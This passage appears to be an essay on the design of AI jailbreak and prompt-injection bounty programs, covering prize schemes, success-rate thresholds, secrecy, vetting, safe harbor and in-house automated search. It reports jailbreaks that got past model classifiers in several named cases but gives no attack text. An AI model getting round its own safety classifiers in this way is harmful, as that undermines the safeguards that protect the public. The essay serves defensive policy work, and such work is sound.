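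The other possible explanation is that few capable people looked for flaws. A researcher who can hijack an AI agent could earn more from OpenAI's security bounty or a contest, and many users may not know the safety bounty exists. The author also suspects that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money, but has no evidence that it does. OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them, so outsiders can't check.

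OpenAI's bounty rules require a prompt injection to work at least half the time, a requirement the author criticizes. A less reliable injection can still do a lot of damage. If one works 5% of the time and 1,000 agents read the page that contains it, it hijacks about 50 of them. The requirement does make reports quicker to check. Five attempts have a 97% chance of reproducing an injection that works half the time, while one that works 5% of the time takes 59 attempts for a 95% chance. But a computer can run 59 attempts cheaply, at least where it can tell whether the attack worked. A reward that rose with the success rate would make more sense than a cutoff.

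We could choose between the two readings if OpenAI published how hard people tried. Anthropic did this for its 2024 bounty, estimating that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, according to VentureBeat. If every hour had the same chance of success, finding none in 3,000 hours would imply a rate of at most about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. At $100 an hour, each jailbreak would then cost at least $100,000 in labor on average.

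That estimate assumes that all participants were equally skilled, which they weren't. In February 2025 Anthropic held another challenge, with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat messages and replies. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. The safeguards had changed since the first test, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a few highly skilled people can succeed where less skilled participants fail after thousands of hours, and a program that pays $250 may never attract such people.

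### One prize and twenty searchers

The four winning teams in Anthropic's challenge shared $55,000. OpenAI's early terms would have given most of the money to whichever team finished first. That difference matters more as jailbreaks get easier to find.

Suppose 20 people search for a universal jailbreak, each with the same independent chance *p* of finding one before the program closes, and the first to succeed wins $50,000. Somebody wins with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^20, so each searcher can expect

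$50,000 × [1 − (1 − *p*)^20] / 20

If *p* is 10%, somebody wins 88% of the time and each searcher can expect about $2,200. If better AI tools raise *p* to 50%, somebody almost always wins, but each searcher's expected payment rises only to $2,500. The average number of searchers who find a jailbreak rises from two to ten. Since only one gets paid, the average number left with a working jailbreak and no payment rises from about one to nine.

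Unpaid finders aren't necessarily dangerous, because many will have reported the jailbreak before learning that they were too late, and the company can then block it. The risk comes from finders who hear that somebody has already won and don't report. As *p* rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that someone who has found a jailbreak is the first to do so falls from 44% to 10%. Her expected reward for reporting therefore falls from about $22,000 to $5,000, even though the company still advertises $50,000.

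The table compares this prize with three alternatives. Under the second scheme, successful searchers share the $50,000 equally when the program closes. The third pays $10,000 to the first person to report each distinct weakness. Its results are calculated for five weaknesses, with each successful searcher finding one at random. The fourth pays each searcher a $2,000 retainer for taking part, plus $1,000 for a jailbreak. The first three columns of figures give the results at *p* = 10%, then *p* = 50%. The last column shows how much a searcher gains on average by working hard enough to raise her own chance from 10% to 50% when everyone else's is already 50%.

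| Scheme | Company pays | Each searcher expects | Unpaid finders | Gain from harder work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finder takes all | $43,900; $50,000 | $2,200; $2,500 | 1.1; 9.0 | $2,000 |
| Equal shares | $43,900; $50,000 | $2,200; $2,500 | 0; 0 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 per distinct weakness | $16,600; $43,900 | $830; $2,200 | 0.3; 5.6 | $1,760 |
| Retainer plus $1,000 | $42,000; $50,000 | $2,100; $2,500 | 0; 0 | $400 |

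Splitting the prize among everyone who finds the jailbreak costs the company no more than giving it all to the first finder, and it gives late finders a reason to report. But finders can cheat by passing the jailbreak to friends. If ten people split a $50,000 prize, each gets $5,000. If one of them has a friend submit the jailbreak too, the pair gets two of eleven shares, or about $9,100. The company also has to delay payment until the program closes, which is awkward for an ongoing program like OpenAI's.

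Paying for each distinct weakness rewards what the company needs, which is knowledge of holes it hasn't closed. Of the four schemes, this is also the only one in which the expected payment rises much as searching gets easier. Anthropic's offer for each "novel" jailbreak is close to this scheme. Deciding what is new is difficult. A company could build a fix for the first reported jailbreak and refuse to pay for later ones that the fix blocks, but researchers would have to trust the company's test. In the example, more than half of the successful finders still go unpaid at *p* = 50%. A small payment for duplicates that arrive before the fix would give them a reason to report.

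A retainer contract can require searchers to hand over whatever they find, so nobody has to win a race to be paid. The weakness, shown in the last column, is that someone who has already received $2,000 gains only $400 on average from the extra work and may do the minimum. The company can drop people who never find anything, but even a diligent searcher may find nothing against a strong model.

First-finder prizes do little harm while success is rare, as it appears to be for the best-defended models. The larger problem at present is that they may not cover the cost of searching. Searching the strongest models with FAR.AI's software would probably cost more than $14,000. A $50,000 prize could cover that cost for at most three people, and with 20 searchers, each would have expected winnings of only $2,200. Free model access, which Anthropic provides, or a retainer would help more than a modest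 increase in the prize. For a model that many people can break, payment per distinct weakness seems better.

### Secrecy agreements

Researchers can usually publish the details of a software flaw once the vendor ships a fix, but the jailbreak programs are much stricter. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for the biology bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants say that the program exists and that they took part, but they need its permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already blocked, or to describe the classifiers or the test questions.

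There are good reasons to keep some details of these programs confidential. A list of biological questions that a company considers dangerous would help an attacker. A blocked jailbreak may still work on another model or a later version, and publishing it gives attackers a starting point for variations.

But secrecy removes much of what researchers gain besides money. A participant in Anthropic's program can tell an employer only that she took part, whereas other security researchers can point to published flaws credited to them. She also can't publicly dispute a decision not to pay her, since she would have to describe the jailbreak. Other AI companies with the same weakness don't hear about it unless the company running the program tells them, and the public can't tell whether anyone succeeded in a program that announced no winners.

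Much of this secrecy could be temporary or partial. A company could keep the questions and the full text of each jailbreak private but publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the number of successes and the time each fix took. It could let finders describe a method in general terms after a fixed period, unless it could show that the method still worked. Anthropic published some of these figures for its 2024 bounty without showing attackers how to reproduce the jailbreaks.

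### Vetting

Both companies also choose who takes part. OpenAI asks for an applicant's name, affiliation and experience, and invites biological specialists it already trusts. Anthropic reviews applications continuously and admits people through HackerOne. Vetting makes sense when participants receive dangerous questions or may obtain dangerous answers. Without requiring deposits or limiting submissions, vetting also keeps out the careless reports that flood open programs.

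A company that selects participants by application may turn away people whose talent doesn't appear on the form. The lawyer who led Gray Swan's first contest had no obvious qualification for it. Someone who stumbles on a universal jailbreak in ordinary use would also have to apply and sign the agreement before she could expect a reward. The forum post suggests a clearer route into private programs, such as a test environment without sensitive information where newcomers can show what they can do.

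Gray Swan's public contests use models with their safeguards on, while its private ones sometimes use models without safeguards and admit only vetted people who have signed secrecy agreements. AI companies could do something similar by letting anyone try to extract a harmless secret, such as the ending of the bookshop's detective novel, from a model protected by the same kind of classifier. Those who succeeded could then apply to work on the biological questions. The harmless test would identify people who can get past a classifier, though it wouldn't measure whether answers about biology were accurate.

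### Legal protection and shared reports

Trying to jailbreak a model usually breaks the company's terms of use, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some disclosure policies include a safe harbor, a promise not to pursue people who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws but only 18% of the others. In total, about 54 of the 264 companies they studied, or one in five, offer one. Many policies are also vague about what the law requires. Among those that don't mention AI but tell researchers to comply with the law, three-quarters don't name a specific law.

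A safe harbor is easy for a company to offer and removes a reason to keep quiet about flaws, which matters most to independent researchers who can't afford a lawyer. The main objection is that a malicious user could claim to be a researcher after being caught. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring people to register a test account beforehand, or to report a jailbreak promptly and not use it further. Registration doesn't protect people who discover a jailbreak by accident, so a company would need both rules. A safe harbor also binds only the company that offers it, so a government could still prosecute someone who obtains instructions for a weapon, and OpenAI warns testers that they must still obey the terms of any outside service they involve.

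Piao and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for standard reports, legal protection and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. A standard report might give the exact model version, the prompt, and the number of attempts and successes. This could help companies reproduce flaws faster and spot duplicates more easily. It would do little to keep out spam, because an AI model can fill in the form as easily as a person can.

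Relaying reports would help most when a flaw affects several companies. Many applications run on another company's model, so a customer who finds a flaw in a bookshop's chatbot may not know whether the bookshop or the model's developer can fix it. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either pass such reports on or name the model they use. A central body could also warn every developer whose model has the same weakness, much as the CERT Coordination Center does for software.

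The objection to sharing jailbreaks is that each additional recipient could leak them, and a central collection of jailbreaks that still work would be an attractive target for thieves. Some companies might also not act on the warnings. Sharing is therefore easiest to justify when a jailbreak has been shown to work on several models, since each affected company needs to know. If a jailbreak works on only one model, the finder can report it to that model's developer alone.

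### When a company should search for itself

A company can avoid many of these problems by finding jailbreaks before outsiders do. It needs no safe harbor or secrecy agreement for its own software, and nobody outside ends up with a working jailbreak.

Automated search for conventional flaws is already cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that, in one run, the company's AI system confirmed 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control, and drafted fixes for them. Using the model cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* argues that defenders have an advantage over attackers because they have direct access to their own code and earlier access to the best models. A company searching for jailbreaks has similar advantages, since it can study its classifiers from the inside and test them without paying per-token fees or risking account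 closure. CyberScoop reported in September that researchers are also training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attacks.

A company with a weakly defended model should search for jailbreaks itself before offering bounties. FAR.AI found a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, so offering outsiders $50,000 for something similar would make no sense. Automated search also tends to find the weaknesses that an attacker with the same tools would find, so fixing them removes the ones most likely to be rediscovered.

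The prize example gives a rough value for searching first when a model is better defended. Suppose a company spends $14,000 on its own search and fixes enough weaknesses to cut each outsider's chance of success from 50% to 10%. It saves only about $6,100 in expected prize money, but there are also about eight fewer unpaid finders. The search is worth it if the company would pay at least about $1,000 to avoid each unpaid finder, and that price seems low for a universal jailbreak on biological questions.

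In-house search has limits too. A company's tools share the blind spots of the people and models that built them, and in FAR.AI's tests, expertise helped find many more jailbreaks on some models. The company also has to pay experts to read the results when no machine can judge whether an answer gives real help. And a company that wants to release a model has a reason to stop looking early. Outsiders at Amazon found the Fable 5 bypass. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), that bypass prompted the US export controls.

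Outsiders can also work inside the company. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from the firm Cathedral would work alongside its staff, using its models to test its defenses. A company could do the same for jailbreaks by paying a retainer to people who bring unfamiliar methods. Before each release, it could run its own search until it stops finding new weaknesses, then bring in the retained researchers, and keep a bounty open for whatever both have missed. It should repeat the search whenever it changes the model or its classifiers, because finding nothing in one version is weak evidence about the next.
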